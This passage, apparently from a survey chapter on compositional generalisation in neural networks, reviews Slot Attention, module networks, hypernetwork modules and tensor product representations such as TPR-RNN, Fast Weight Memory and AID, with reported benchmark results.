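ESBN and CoRelNet, the relational networks described above, received each object as a separate image. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced a way to find the objects in a whole scene.

A convolutional network first turns the image into N feature vectors, x₁ to x_N, one for each image location. The K slots, s₁ to s_K, start as random draws from a single Gaussian distribution whose mean and spread the network learns. Three rounds of the following steps then refine them:

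1. The network scores every location against every slot: Mᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ) · q(sⱼ) / √D, where k and q are learned linear maps and D is the length of the vectors they produce.
2. Softmax turns the scores into shares, separately for each location: Aᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ), where the sum runs over the slots.
3. Each slot averages the locations in proportion to its shares: uⱼ = Σᵢ (Aᵢⱼ / Σₙ Aₙⱼ) v(xᵢ), where v is another learned linear map.
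4. A GRU combines the average uⱼ with the old slot to give the new one, and a small feed-forward network adds a correction. All slots share the same weights.

The important step in Slot Attention is the softmax, which makes each location's weights add up to one across the slots, so whatever share one slot gains, the others lose. In ordinary attention, each query's weights add up to one across the inputs, so two slots could both put all their weight on the same cube and ignore the ball. If a location on the cube scores 3 with slot A and 1 with slot B, slot A gets 88% of that location and slot B gets 12%. Slot A's average then moves towards the cube's features, which tends to raise its scores at the cube's other locations and reduce slot B's share of them. *When Slots Compete* (2026) describes the procedure as a learned version of soft k-means clustering, with the slots as cluster centres.

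All slots share their weights and differ only in their random starting values, so no slot can specialise in cubes or in the left half of the picture. Locatello and colleagues proved that shuffling the starting slots shuffles the outputs in the same way and changes nothing else. Any slot can therefore hold any object, and a user can add slots at test time for scenes with more objects than any in training. Some networks use the same competition between slots to find roles instead of objects.

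Training needs no labels, because the objective is to reproduce the original image. A decoder turns each slot into a picture and a mask marking the pixels the slot accounts for, and a softmax over the masks determines how much each picture contributes to each pixel. Locatello and colleagues compared the resulting grouping of pixels with the true objects on three synthetic datasets, using a score that is 100 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one. Slot Attention scored 98.8, 91.3 and 99.5, excluding one outlying run from the last figure. When an ordinary feed-forward network produced the slot vectors instead, the scores were 60.4, 60.3 and 25.1.

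These scores show that the slots find objects in familiar kinds of scene, but not whether the network can handle new combinations of objects.

### When a network must recombine objects correctly

Suppose every picture in a training set shows two shapes at about the same height. Each shape appears at every height somewhere in the set, but no picture has one at the top and the other at the bottom. In *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023) worked out when a network trained on such pictures is certain to represent the missing combinations correctly. They call a training set slot-supported if every possible state of each object occurs somewhere in it, even if many combinations do not.

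Their theorem applies to autoencoders, which consist of an encoder g that turns an image into slots and a decoder f that turns slots back into an image. It has four main conditions:

- In the images, each pixel depends on at most one object, which rules out overlap. The pixels of one object must also share information, so that the object cannot fall apart into two unrelated pieces.
- The training set is slot-supported and convex, meaning that any scene lying between two training scenes also belongs to it.
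- The decoder draws each slot separately and adds up the pictures: f(z) = Σₖ φₖ(zₖ), where zₖ is the k-th slot and φₖ the function that draws it. On the training data, each pixel it draws must also depend on only one slot.
- The encoder correctly inverts the decoder, both on training images and on images made from recombined slots.

The additive decoder deals with half of the problem. Its drawing of one shape at the top cannot depend on where the other shape is, so a drawing that is right in one combination is right in all of them. The encoder has no such structure, and nothing in ordinary training tells it what to do with a picture that has one shape at the top and the other at the bottom. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore added a consistency loss:

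L = E ‖g(f(z′)) − z′‖²

To compute this loss, the model encodes two training images and builds a new set of slots z′ by choosing each slot at random from one image or the other. It then draws an image from z′ and encodes that image. The loss is the average squared difference between z′ and the slots recovered from the drawn image. If this loss and the ordinary reconstruction error are both zero, the theorem guarantees a correct representation of every new combination.

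They then tested each condition on Slot Attention, using images of two shapes that never overlap. The table gives R² (1 is a perfect fit) on combinations missing from training. Every version scored 0.99 on combinations seen in training.

| Version | How well slots match the true objects | Reconstruction of the image |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Slot Attention | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Additive decoder | 0.83 | 0.72 |
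| Additive decoder and consistency loss | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, with fixed starting slots | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The standard decoder fails the additivity condition because the softmax over masks lets one slot's mask change another's. Fixing the decoder alone barely improved the whole network, since the encoder still failed on the new images. Most of the improvement in matching the objects came from the consistency loss, which in effect adds the missing combinations to the training data as images the network generates itself. Fixed starting slots helped because random ones make the encoder's output vary from run to run, so the loss is hard to minimise.

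The theorem excludes scenes in which objects hide one another or otherwise interact, which Wiedemer and colleagues name as its main restriction. They also warn that swapping slots at random could produce absurd scenes, such as one with two backgrounds. The definition of a slot-supported set also requires every complete state of each object, including its shape and colour together, to occur in training. The guarantee therefore covers a familiar red cube next to a familiar blue ball, but not a blue cube when training contained only red ones.

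### New combinations of properties

Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, tested the blue-cube case. They generated scenes of several objects in three synthetic worlds and trained a transformer to answer questions about them. In one of these worlds, CLEVRTex, shape, size and material combine into 192 possible objects. They set aside 20% of the combinations for testing and trained on 80%, 40% or 20% of the total. Every training set had 40,000 images, so the harder versions covered fewer combinations with the same amount of data.

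The question-answering network was tested with two kinds of input. The first was the output of DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model that represents an image as 256 vectors, one per patch. The second was seven slots that Slot Attention learned from that output. The table gives accuracy on questions about CLEVRTex scenes made of unseen objects.

| Combinations in training | Patches, 2-layer network | Slots, 2-layer network | Patches, 5-layer network | Slots, 5-layer network |
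|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69.5% | 76.5% | 85.4% | 82.5% |
| 40% | 58.8% | 71.1% | 70.3% | 73.3% |
| 20% | 50.0% | 55.6% | 55.4% | 55.5% |

Kapl and colleagues conclude that slots are superior in the harder settings. That holds for the small answering network, although in two of the three worlds the gains were at most one or two points. With the larger network, the advantage on the hardest split was only 0.0 to 0.4 points in all three worlds. The clearer benefit is that slots need less computation. In one world, the patch version needed 1.5 times as much computation to match the slots on the easiest split, and it gained 3.5 points after three times as much. Slots also did better when there were fewer training images.

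The competition between slots seems to contribute more than compression. Kapl and colleagues replaced the slots with seven cluster centres from ordinary k-means, which involves no learning. Accuracy on the easiest CLEVRTex split was then 32.6 points below that of the patches with the larger network.

Another version of the model received the true list of each object's properties instead of an image. It was nearly perfect on the unseen objects after training on 80% of the combinations, but struggled to reach 80% accuracy after training on 20%. A perfect division into objects and properties therefore doesn't guarantee that the network reading it will generalise to new combinations.

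### A relational network on top of slots

When several objects share one image, slots give the relational bottleneck separate object representations to compare. Webb, Mondal and Cohen (2023), in *Systematic Visual Reasoning through Object-Centric Relational Abstraction*, combined slots with this bottleneck in a network called OCRA. One obstacle is that slots come out in random order. CoRelNet's similarity matrix has a fixed meaning only if the first row always belongs to the first object, so with randomly ordered slots the same ABA pattern could produce different matrices.

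OCRA solves this by splitting each slot into a feature vector z, which describes what the object looks like, and a position vector m, which records where it is. For each pair of objects j and k it computes

rⱼₖ = (W zⱼ · W zₖ) w + W′mⱼ + W′mₖ

where W and W′ are learned matrices and w is a learned vector. The dot product compares how the two objects look, and the position terms tag the result with the places it relates. A transformer then receives only these tagged comparisons and looks for patterns among them, such as a match between the two ends of a row.

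Webb, Mondal and Cohen used the four tasks that they and others had designed for ESBN, but put all the objects of a problem in one image and moved each by up to five pixels at random. They trained on 5 characters and tested on the other 95. They had pretrained the slots on 180,000 images of other characters, after removing any that resembled the test items. In this condition OCRA beat the next-best networks by up to 25 points. ESBN and CoRelNet did badly even with the same slots, regardless of how many characters they were trained on. The table shows the results on two of the tasks when Webb, Mondal and Cohen changed one part at a time.

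| Version | Match-to-sample | Identity rules |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 85.3% | 92.8% |
| A 4 × 4 grid of image patches in place of slots | 56.6% | 84.4% |
| No training of the slots beforehand | 58.7% | 53.5% |
| Slots passed directly to the transformer | 74.8% | 81.2% |
| Position not separated from appearance | 50.3% | 75.4% |
| Learned one-number summary in place of the dot product | 50.7% | 48.1% |
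| Guessing | 50% | 25% |

The learned summary, like the dot product, compresses each pair into a single number. Its failure shows that compression alone doesn't produce a general comparison, and that the dot product supplies a bias the model did not learn in training. The other large drop in performance came from skipping the slots' pretraining. OCRA learned a rule from five characters after learning what counts as an object from a far larger and more varied set.

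On a set of 23 visual classification tasks, OCRA did slightly better than a competing attention network at judging whether objects were the same or different, but slightly worse on spatial relations. Comparing all pairs of objects also takes a lot of computation in scenes with many objects.

### Factorised codes are not enough

A more general idea lies behind slots, which is that a representation with a separate part for each ingredient of a scene should make recombination easy. Researchers call such a code disentangled or factorised when each property, such as shape, size or horizontal position, has its own component. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested whether codes of this kind deliver it. They trained autoencoders on pictures of single objects, with various penalties that push the code towards factorisation, and withheld images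 in three ways:

- One small region of the possible combinations, such as ellipses of one size and a certain range of angles in the bottom right corner. Training included ellipses there at other angles.
- A whole range of combinations, such as every square in the right half of the picture. Training included other shapes on the right and squares on the left.
- An entire range of one property, such as every object in the right half.

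All the networks handled the small region and none handled either of the wider gaps, regardless of how factorised their codes were. Factorisation only changed the form of the errors. When a square belonged on the right, networks with mixed codes tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while networks with more factorised codes drew the most similar shape they had seen there.

Montero and colleagues tested the decoder without an encoder, giving it the true properties of each image as separate numbers. Although this code was perfectly factorised, the decoder still failed to draw the square on the right. The input specified a square on the right, but the decoder had learned to draw squares only on the left. They concluded that both kinds of network succeed on the small region because it resembles the training images.

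This fits Wiedemer and colleagues' theorem, in which each pixel depends on only one object. Shape and position cannot be separated this way, because every pixel of the square depends on both. A decoder that added a "square" picture to a "right" picture would not draw a square on the right. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) likewise reports that factorised codes fail to generalise when factors interact. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024), from the same group as the 2021 study, reports a partial gain for slots. When training had covered all the combinations for the other objects, a simple slot network reconstructed objects with withheld ranges of colour or rotation better than a network without slots.

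*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes the relation between factorised codes and recombination as still open to debate. It also criticises tests that withhold only one corner of the space of combinations from training, because a test item may then share all but one of its relevant properties with a training item.

### Five ways to present the same facts

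Ootani (2026), in *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers*, asked a similar question about networks that only have to look up an answer, whereas those Montero and colleagues tested had to draw. The world has a left and a right object, each with one of four colours and one of four shapes, which gives 256 possible states. Each question is about the colour or the shape of one object, so there are four kinds. Ootani trained the network on three kinds and withheld the fourth, the shape of the right object. The network had learned shapes from the left object and had answered questions about the right object's colour, so the withheld kind only required it to combine the two.

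Ootani gave the state to transformers of 6,000 to 10,000 parameters in five forms: as words, as a separate learned vector for each property, as a string of zeros and ones marking each property, and as two artificial mixtures, one mild and one severe. Each form fully determined the answer. After training, accuracy on the withheld questions was between 14.6% and 22.7%, at or below chance (25%). Networks up to 25 times larger also did no better than chance.

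When the networks that received factorised codes failed, they had stored the correct shape but linked the question to the wrong position. A simple classifier could read the right-hand object's shape from their final internal state about 95% of the time. Yet when the two shapes differed, these networks answered with the left-hand object's shape in 71% or 87% of cases, depending on the code.

The form of the input did matter once training included some of the withheld questions. With 20% of them in training, accuracy on the rest was between 82% and 96% for the codes that were easy to read, and about 48% for the severe mixture. In a further comparison of four mixtures of equal length, accuracy fell from 93% to 34% as the properties became harder to extract with a linear classifier. So a clean code reduces the number of examples a network needs, but the network still needs some.

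An earlier version of the paper also credited shared input weights with a 5.7-point advantage over separate vectors. Ootani withdrew the claim after finding that the advantage came from the initial size of the input vectors and vanished when the state had its own position in the sequence. The main negative result is also limited, because the task had only three kinds of question. A lookup table fits such training data easily, so training put little pressure on the networks to learn a rule.

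### Neural module networks

Slots divide the content into objects, and the network that reads them handles the rule. Neural module networks, which Jacob Andreas and colleagues introduced in 2016, divide the rule as well. They answer a question about an image by assembling a network for that question. For "Is there a cube left of a ball?", one module finds cubes, another finds balls, and a third uses both results to check whether a cube is left of a ball. "Is there a ball left of a cup?" uses the same "left of" module with different inputs. In the original version, a parser analysed the question's grammar to choose the modules and connect them.

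Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Generalization*, measured how much this helps. Their test, SQOOP, shows five letters or digits scattered over an image and asks whether one is left of, right of, above or below another. With 36 symbols and four relations, there are 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 possible questions. In the hardest version, each symbol appears as the first item with only one other symbol as the second, so training covers 144 questions and the networks are tested on the other 4,896. Every training set has a million examples, so the hard versions have few questions but many images for each. The images always contain both symbols plus others that would make the answer "yes", so a network cannot succeed just by checking whether the right symbols are present.

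Bahdanau and colleagues used three copies of one general type of module. The first depends on the word for the first symbol (X), the second on the word for the second symbol (Y) and the third on the word for the relation. They compared three ways of connecting them:

- In the tree, the X module and the Y module each receive the image, and the relation module receives their two outputs.
- In the chain, the X module receives the image, the Y module receives the X module's output, and the relation module receives the Y module's output.
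- The chain with shortcuts also gives the image to every module.

The tree solved every version of the test almost perfectly, including the hardest. The chain was barely better than guessing on unseen pairs, even when training paired each symbol with 18 others, although it had little difficulty when training covered every question. Adding the shortcuts raised its accuracy to about that of networks with no modules. All three layouts have modules and receive the question words in the same way, but they differ in the information each module receives. In the tree, the module for Y never receives anything about X, and the relation module can judge locations without information about which symbols they belong to. In the chain, the module for Y works on an input that already depends on X, so it can learn responses that suit particular pairs.

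Among networks without modules, MAC, which repeatedly attends to parts of the question and the image, performed best. Its average error rate on the hardest version was 13.7%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, compared with 34.7% for FiLM, which uses the question to rescale the image features. In 3 of 15 runs, MAC's error rate was only about 0.5%, and in those runs one part of the network attended strongly to X and another to Y. Training had therefore produced, by chance, a division of labour similar to the tree's in a few runs.

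Bahdanau and colleagues gave the tree network the right layout by hand, an advantage the other networks lacked. *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021) also found that module networks generalised better than MAC and FiLM on SQOOP, but noted that the hand-supplied layout makes a direct comparison impossible.

### Learning the layout

If a network could find the layout itself, its design would need much less prior knowledge. Bahdanau and colleagues trained a network to choose between the tree and the chain by averaging its answers over the two layouts, weighted by a learned probability. They tried Residual modules, in which the question word sets all the weights, and Find modules, in which it only scales shared weights. The table gives results on the hardest version of SQOOP.

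| Module type | Tree probability at the start | Tree probability at the end | Errors on unseen questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.1 | 0.08 | 31.9% |
| Residual | 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.6% |
| Residual | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.2% |
| Find | 0.1 | 0.00 | 47.5% |
| Find | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.8% |
| Find | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.4% |

The outcome depended mostly on the starting point. A network that initially gave the tree layout a 10% probability ended with the chain, because both layouts can fit the training data and nothing in training favours the one that generalises. Bahdanau and colleagues consider 10% a generous start, since a task with longer questions has an enormous number of possible layouts. Earlier methods for predicting layouts needed several thousand correct examples to start learning. In one case, the Residual network reached 1.6% errors without settling on a layout, which Bahdanau and colleagues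 call counterintuitive.

In another experiment, the tree was fixed and each module learned which words of the question to attend to. The result depended heavily on how many partners each symbol had in training. With one partner, the network had an average error rate of 27.2%. With two, 9 of 10 runs were almost perfect and one failed with a 26% error rate. With 18, all 10 runs succeeded.

### Whether modules specialise by themselves

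A module is useful in new combinations only if it carries out a single operation. In the SQOOP runs where modules learned which words to use, Bahdanau and colleagues measured this with a score that is 1 if each of the two symbol words has a module devoted to it, and 0 if one has none. With one partner per symbol, only runs with a high score tended to generalise. With two partners, many runs generalised at a score of about 0.6. Specialisation therefore sometimes emerged without supervision, but it was least reliable when training data were sparse, which is when generalisation depended on it most.

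Wiring can force specialisation. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) studies functions of the form

f(x₁, x₂) = χ[ψ₁(x₁) + ψ₂(x₂)]

in which each input has its own transformation and a final function χ acts on the sum. A bell-shaped function of two inputs has this form, with ψ₁ and ψ₂ as squares and χ as an exponential. In the modular network, x₁ and x₂ pass through separate blocks, and each block did learn a quadratic function, apart from a constant shift and scale that the final stage can undo. This allowed the network to handle input combinations outside the region covered by training. The title's claim about regularisation points to a softer method, in which a penalty during training produces the modular connections without a designer drawing them.

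### Which training combinations reveal the modules

Even a network with a suitable modular architecture can learn the wrong modules if the combinations seen in training are consistent with several possible sets of modules. *Discovering modular solutions that generalize compositionally* (Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2023) studied when this happens, using hypernetworks, in which one network outputs the weights of another. *Modular Deep Learning* (2023) explains the link with modules through the formula φ = Wα. Each column of W is a complete set of weights, which can be regarded as one module, and α specifies how much of each module goes into the weights φ for the current task.

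In Schug and colleagues' setting, a "teacher" network of this kind generates tasks by combining hidden modules, and a "student" network learns from examples of those tasks. The training tasks have compositional support if every module occurs in at least one task, and connected support if no group of modules occurs only in isolation from the rest. If both conditions hold, a student that has the teacher's structure and fits the tasks perfectly has recovered the modules, up to a linear transformation, and can handle combinations that were never in training. This matters because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of modules.

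Suppose there are four modules, A, B, C and D, and each task combines two of them:

| Training combinations | Every module occurs | All modules linked |
|---|---|---|
| A+B, B+C | No, D is missing | No |
| A+B, C+D | Yes | No |
| A+B, B+C, C+D | Yes | Yes, through B and C |

In the middle row, A+C is risky even though training included both modules. A network with two hidden units shows why. With weights w₁ and w₂, it computes max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x). If modules A and C each contribute weights of (1, −1), either module alone gives |x|, but together they give weights of (2, −2) and an output of 2|x|.

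Suppose the student has instead stored C as (−1, 1). Swapping the hidden units doesn't change their sum, so the student still correctly outputs |x| for C alone. But A and C together now give weights of (0, 0), so the output is zero for every x. If training never combines a module from the A+B group with one from the C+D group, the student can swap the hidden units for the whole C+D group and still fit all the training data. Adding one kind of task that combines B with C is enough to reveal the mismatch.

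*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) divides the problem similarly for language models that write out their reasoning. It first examines whether training can recover reusable skills and the mechanisms that pass intermediate results between them, and then whether the recovered parts combine correctly on new problems. It proves that certain conditions are sufficient for recovery.

Such conditions describe what the data make possible for a learner of a suitable form, and other learners may not benefit. Ootani's three kinds of training question were linked in a similar way, since "left" occurred with both shape and colour, and colour occurred with both "left" and "right". Despite these links, the tiny transformers, which had no separate modules for position and property, failed on the shape of the right object.

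## Binding fillers to roles with tensor products

Ootani's tiny transformers often answered with the shape of the wrong object, which is a failure of binding. Slots avoid part of the problem by giving each object its own vector. Tensor products are a more general method. One multiplication binds a filler to a role and another retrieves it, and both work the same way for any filler.

### Smolensky's construction

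The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky developed the method partly in reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument that neural networks cannot represent structure. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, first describes a structure as a set of filler-role pairs. The string "aba", for example, consists of "a" in the role of first letter, "b" in the role of second letter and "a" in the role of third letter. Every filler and every role has its own vector. To bind a filler f to a role r, the network multiplies each number in f by each number in r. The result, f rᵀ, is a table of products known as the tensor product or outer product. The whole structure is the sum of these tables:

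T = Σᵢ fᵢ rᵢᵀ

T is a tensor product representation, or TPR. To find out what fills role i, the network multiplies T by an unbinding vector uᵢ, whose dot product is 1 with rᵢ and 0 with every other role:

T uᵢ = Σⱼ fⱼ (rⱼ · uᵢ) = fᵢ

Smolensky proved that each filler can be recovered exactly from the tensor product representation if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

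### "Ann sees Bill" in two dimensions

Vectors of two numbers allow only two independent roles, so this example covers the subject and object of "Ann sees Bill" and leaves out the verb. Ann is (1, 0) and Bill is (0, 1). The role vectors, (1, 0) for subject and (0, 1) for object, are orthogonal (their dot product is 0). The table shows T for "Ann sees Bill" and "Bill sees Ann".

| Sentence | First row of T | Second row of T |
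|---|---|---|
| Ann sees Bill | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Bill sees Ann | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Adding the vectors for Ann and Bill would give (1, 1) for both sentences, but T differs between them. When role vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, each is its own unbinding vector. To find who is seeing, the network takes the dot product of each row of T with (1, 0), the role vector for the one who sees. For "Ann sees Bill" this gives (1, 0), the vector for Ann.

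Now suppose the roles overlap. Subject is still (1, 0), but object is (0.6, 0.8), so their dot product is 0.6. The rows of T for "Ann sees Bill" become (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying T by the subject vector gives (1, 0.6), which is Ann plus 0.6 times Bill. Smolensky calls the unwanted Bill component intrusion and shows that, for role vectors of equal length, its size is the cosine of the angle between them.

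The correct unbinding vector removes the leak. For the subject it is (1, −0.75), which has a dot product of 1 with the subject vector and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 with the object vector. Multiplying T by it gives (1, 0), the vector for Ann. As the role vectors get closer together, the unbinding vector gets longer and can magnify small errors in T. At a cosine of 0.99, it is about seven times as long as the role vector. Adding a third role for the verb would make exact retrieval of all three fillers impossible, because three two-dimensional vectors cannot be linearly independent.

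The unbinding vector depends only on the roles, so it works for any filler. If Carol is (2, −3), the rows of T for "Carol sees Bill" are (2, 0) and (−2.4, 0.8), and multiplying by (1, −0.75) recovers (2, −3). Carol need not have appeared in training. This is the systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, provided that the right role and filler vectors are already available.

Smolensky also showed that most earlier network designs were special cases of tensor product binding. In the orthogonal example, the first column of T is the subject's filler and the second column is the object's, so T works as two separate registers. NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce English, likewise had a separate pool of units for each of seven letter positions.

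Even exact retrieval can give ambiguous answers if the roles are badly chosen. Adding "Carol sees Dan" to the same T would bind Ann and Carol to subject and Bill and Dan to object. The sum would be the same as for "Ann sees Dan" and "Carol sees Bill" together. Smolensky discusses the same confusion with pairs of letters, and avoids it by making the role more specific. Here, Bill could fill the role "seen by Ann". This role has parts of its own, so the binding becomes a product of three vectors, called a third-order tensor.

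### TPR-RNN: learning the roles and fillers

In Smolensky's system, a designer chooses the roles, the fillers and their vectors. In *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations*, Smolensky, Lee and colleagues (2016) applied the algebra to bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks built on short stories about people who move around and pick things up. In *Learning to Reason with Third-Order Tensor Products*, Schlag and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a network to learn the vectors itself from the same tasks.

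Their network, TPR-RNN, reads a story one sentence at a time. For "Mary went to the kitchen", a suitable decomposition has three parts: the entity Mary, the relation "is at" and the target "kitchen". Mary and "is at" together form the role, and "kitchen" is the filler. Small feed-forward networks compute these vectors from a single vector for the whole sentence, and the memory is then updated in three steps:

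1. Look up whatever the memory holds for Mary and "is at", such as "office".
2. Subtract that binding from the memory.
3. Add the binding of Mary, "is at" and "kitchen".

The network converts a question such as "Where is Mary?" into an entity vector and a relation vector, which it uses as unbinding vectors. It can chain up to three lookups, using the result of one as the entity in the next. To find the milk, for example, it could first retrieve the person carrying it and then that person's location. All these operations are differentiable, so gradient descent can train the whole system from the answers, without labels for entities or relations.

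When Schlag and Schmidhuber trained one network on all 20 tasks, its average error was 1.34%, against 6.4% for the best earlier model in their comparison. To test systematic generalisation, they added five new names to eight of the tasks. During training, Alex appeared in all eight, Glenn in six, Jordan in four, Mike in two and Logan in one. Accuracy remained high for combinations of name and task that were absent from training.

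The learned vectors were only partly separated. On one task, the vectors for the person in a sentence formed four nearly orthogonal clusters, one for each person, but the vectors for places formed only two, one for the kitchen and bathroom and the other for the garden and hallway.

### Fast Weight Memory

TPR-RNN relies on the division of a story into sentences. Schlag, Munkhdalai and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Learning Associative Inference Using Fast Weight Memory*, removed that help. In Fast Weight Memory (FWM), an LSTM reads one word at a time and produces two key vectors, a value vector v and a number β between 0 and 1. The memory F changes by

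F ← F + β (k₁ ⊗ k₂) ⊗ (v − v_old)

where ⊗ is the tensor product and v_old is the value that the memory currently returns for this pair of keys. If β is 1, the new value replaces the old one, and if β is 0, nothing changes. The name comes from the contrast with ordinary "slow" weights, which stay fixed after training, while F changes with every word.

They tested FWM on bAbI stories joined into one endless sequence, so the network had to overwrite outdated facts. FWM answered 96.75% of the questions correctly. Transformer-XL, a transformer that can also attend to earlier segments of a text, scored 87.66% with about 15 times as many trained weights. When the networks were trained to predict every word instead of only the answers, the gap was smaller, with FWM at 93.04% and Transformer-XL at 90.23%. Both comparisons measured accuracy on the kinds of story the networks had trained on.

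### The TP-Transformer

An attention layer returns a weighted sum of values, which does not explicitly record how the position that asked for information relates to the positions that supplied it. Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing the Transformer with Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving*, therefore added a role vector at each position, alongside the usual query, key and value:

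TP-Attention(Q, K, V, R) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V ⊙ R

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the numbers at the same position in two vectors. This substitute for the full tensor product keeps only its diagonal, so two vectors of 64 numbers give 64 products instead of 4,096.

The resulting network, the TP-Transformer, set a new record on a collection of 56 types of mathematics problem. It is hard to say how much the role vectors contributed. *Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems* (2021) reports accuracies of about 83% for the TP-Transformer and 61% for a standard transformer on mixed arithmetic, but the TP-Transformer was slightly larger and had trained for 1.7 million steps, compared with 700,000 for the standard one.

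A task with no withheld combinations gives a fairer comparison. *Enriching Transformers with Structured Tensor-Product Representations for Abstractive Summarization* (Jiang, Celikyilmaz and colleagues, 2021) compares three networks of similar design trained to summarise texts: a standard transformer, one with the original free role vectors, and one that had to build each role from a learned dictionary of 50 role vectors per layer. The network with free roles did worse than the standard transformer on all four datasets, while the dictionary version did better on three and about the same on the fourth. On a set of BBC news articles, the scores for word overlap with a reference summary were 32.0 for free roles, 34.5 for the standard transformer and 35.8 for the dictionary.

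In the dictionary version, the role vectors mostly encoded grammatical information, and the fillers encoded more of the meaning. The gain therefore came from restricting what the role vectors could hold, since having a separate vector for roles was not enough. Li and colleagues had found something similar when they limited the information in their function embeddings.

### Why linear attention is a tensor product memory

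Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that a common variant of attention already uses Smolensky's formula. Without the softmax, the output of attention for a query q is

y = Σⱼ vⱼ (kⱼ · q) = (Σⱼ vⱼ kⱼᵀ) q = W q

The matrix W is a sum of tensor products of values and keys, so it is the same as T with values as fillers and keys as roles, and the query acts as the unbinding vector. Practical versions of linear attention apply a function φ to the keys and queries and normalise the result, but binding and unbinding work the same way. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) traces the same additive update back to a model that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1992.

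Unlike in Smolensky's scheme, the network learns all the vectors, and nothing requires a key to encode a grammatical role or any other structure. As in his scheme, however, if the keys have d dimensions after φ, at most d of them can be orthogonal, so in longer sequences some stored values interfere with one another. Schlag and colleagues addressed this with the same kind of update as in FWM, which corrects the value stored under a key instead of adding another to it.

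Ordinary attention reduces the leak by storing every key and value separately and applying a softmax to the scores. If the matching key scores 10 and a wrong key scores 6, linear attention without normalisation mixes their values in the ratio 10 to 6, while softmax gives them weights of 0.98 and 0.02. However, the memory ordinary attention needs grows with the length of the text, whereas W stays the same size.

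Softmax attention can also be read as role-filler binding, though less exactly. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Attention as Binding*, treats keys as roles, values as fillers and the running sum across a transformer's layers as the superposition of many bindings. The reading fits best when the keys are nearly orthogonal and each query attends to few positions. It breaks down when one attention head does several jobs or spreads its weight over many positions, and Dhayalkar links the resulting interference to language models' errors with variables. The paper proposes ways to measure the match but is mainly conceptual. Other papers fit tensor products to the internal states of ordinary trained networks, including *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) and *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), which uses a method called DISCOVER.

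### The decomposition problem

The algebra guarantees correct retrieval only if the vectors are right. A trained network has to infer them from its input, and it may do this badly when the input is new. If "Julie" appears in training only in certain kinds of story, then in a different kind the network may compute one vector for Julie when it stores her location and a rather different one when it reads the question. The unbinding vector then no longer matches the role, and other people's locations get mixed into the answer.

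Park, Choi and Lee (2024), in *Attention-based Iterative Decomposition for Tensor Product Representation*, call this the decomposition problem and designed two tests for it.

The first, systematic associative recall, presents a list of word pairs and then one word from a pair, and the network has to supply its partner. The first words come from sets X₁, X₂ and X₃, and the second words come from Y₁ and Y₂. In training, words from X₁ appear with words from Y₁, words from X₂ with words from Y₂, and words from X₃ with words from both. The test combines words from X₁ with words from Y₂. In the hardest version X₃ is empty, so no word appears with words from both Y₁ and Y₂ in training.

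The second test, systematic bAbI, swaps names between groups of bAbI tasks. During training, Daniel, John and Sandra appear in one group and Bill, Fred and Julie in another. The network has seen all the names in training, but not in the kinds of story where the test puts them, so this is a test of lexical generalisation.

FWM's errors on swapped names fit this explanation. In one test story, Julie goes to the office and then to the kitchen, while Bill goes to the hallway and then to the kitchen. Asked where Julie is, FWM answered "office". The role vectors in the sentences about Julie had become less similar to one another, and those in unrelated sentences had become more similar. The same story caused no such problem with Sandra and Daniel, the names from training.

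### Attention-based Iterative Decomposition

Park and colleagues' solution, Attention-based Iterative Decomposition (AID), replaces the simple feed-forward step that produces the roles, fillers and unbinding vectors. A small network makes a first estimate of each component, such as the two keys and the value, from the whole input. The components then compete for parts of the input, as slots do in Slot Attention. After two or three rounds, the results are used in the usual TPR formulas.

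Unlike slots, AID's components are not interchangeable, because the formula requires each vector to be identified as the role or the filler. Each component therefore starts from its own learned estimate instead of a random vector.

The table gives the average word error on systematic bAbI over ten runs.

| Model | Original names | Swapped names | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR-RNN | 0.79% | 8.74% | 0.14 million |
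| TPR-RNN with AID | 0.69% | 5.61% | 0.32 million |
| FWM | 0.79% | 2.85% | 0.73 million |
| FWM with a larger LSTM | 0.75% | 2.16% | 1.89 million |
| FWM with AID | 0.45% | 1.21% | 1.23 million |

AID cut FWM's errors on swapped names by more than half. A larger LSTM also helped, but less than AID and with more parameters. TPR-RNN improved with AID too, though its error was still about eight times as high with swapped names as with the original ones. Much of the remaining error came from particular tasks. On stories that require working out whom a pronoun refers to, AID reduced TPR-RNN's error only from 28.65% to 25.05%, but almost eliminated FWM's 8.13% error. On counting tasks, FWM's error barely changed (5.57% to 5.33%).

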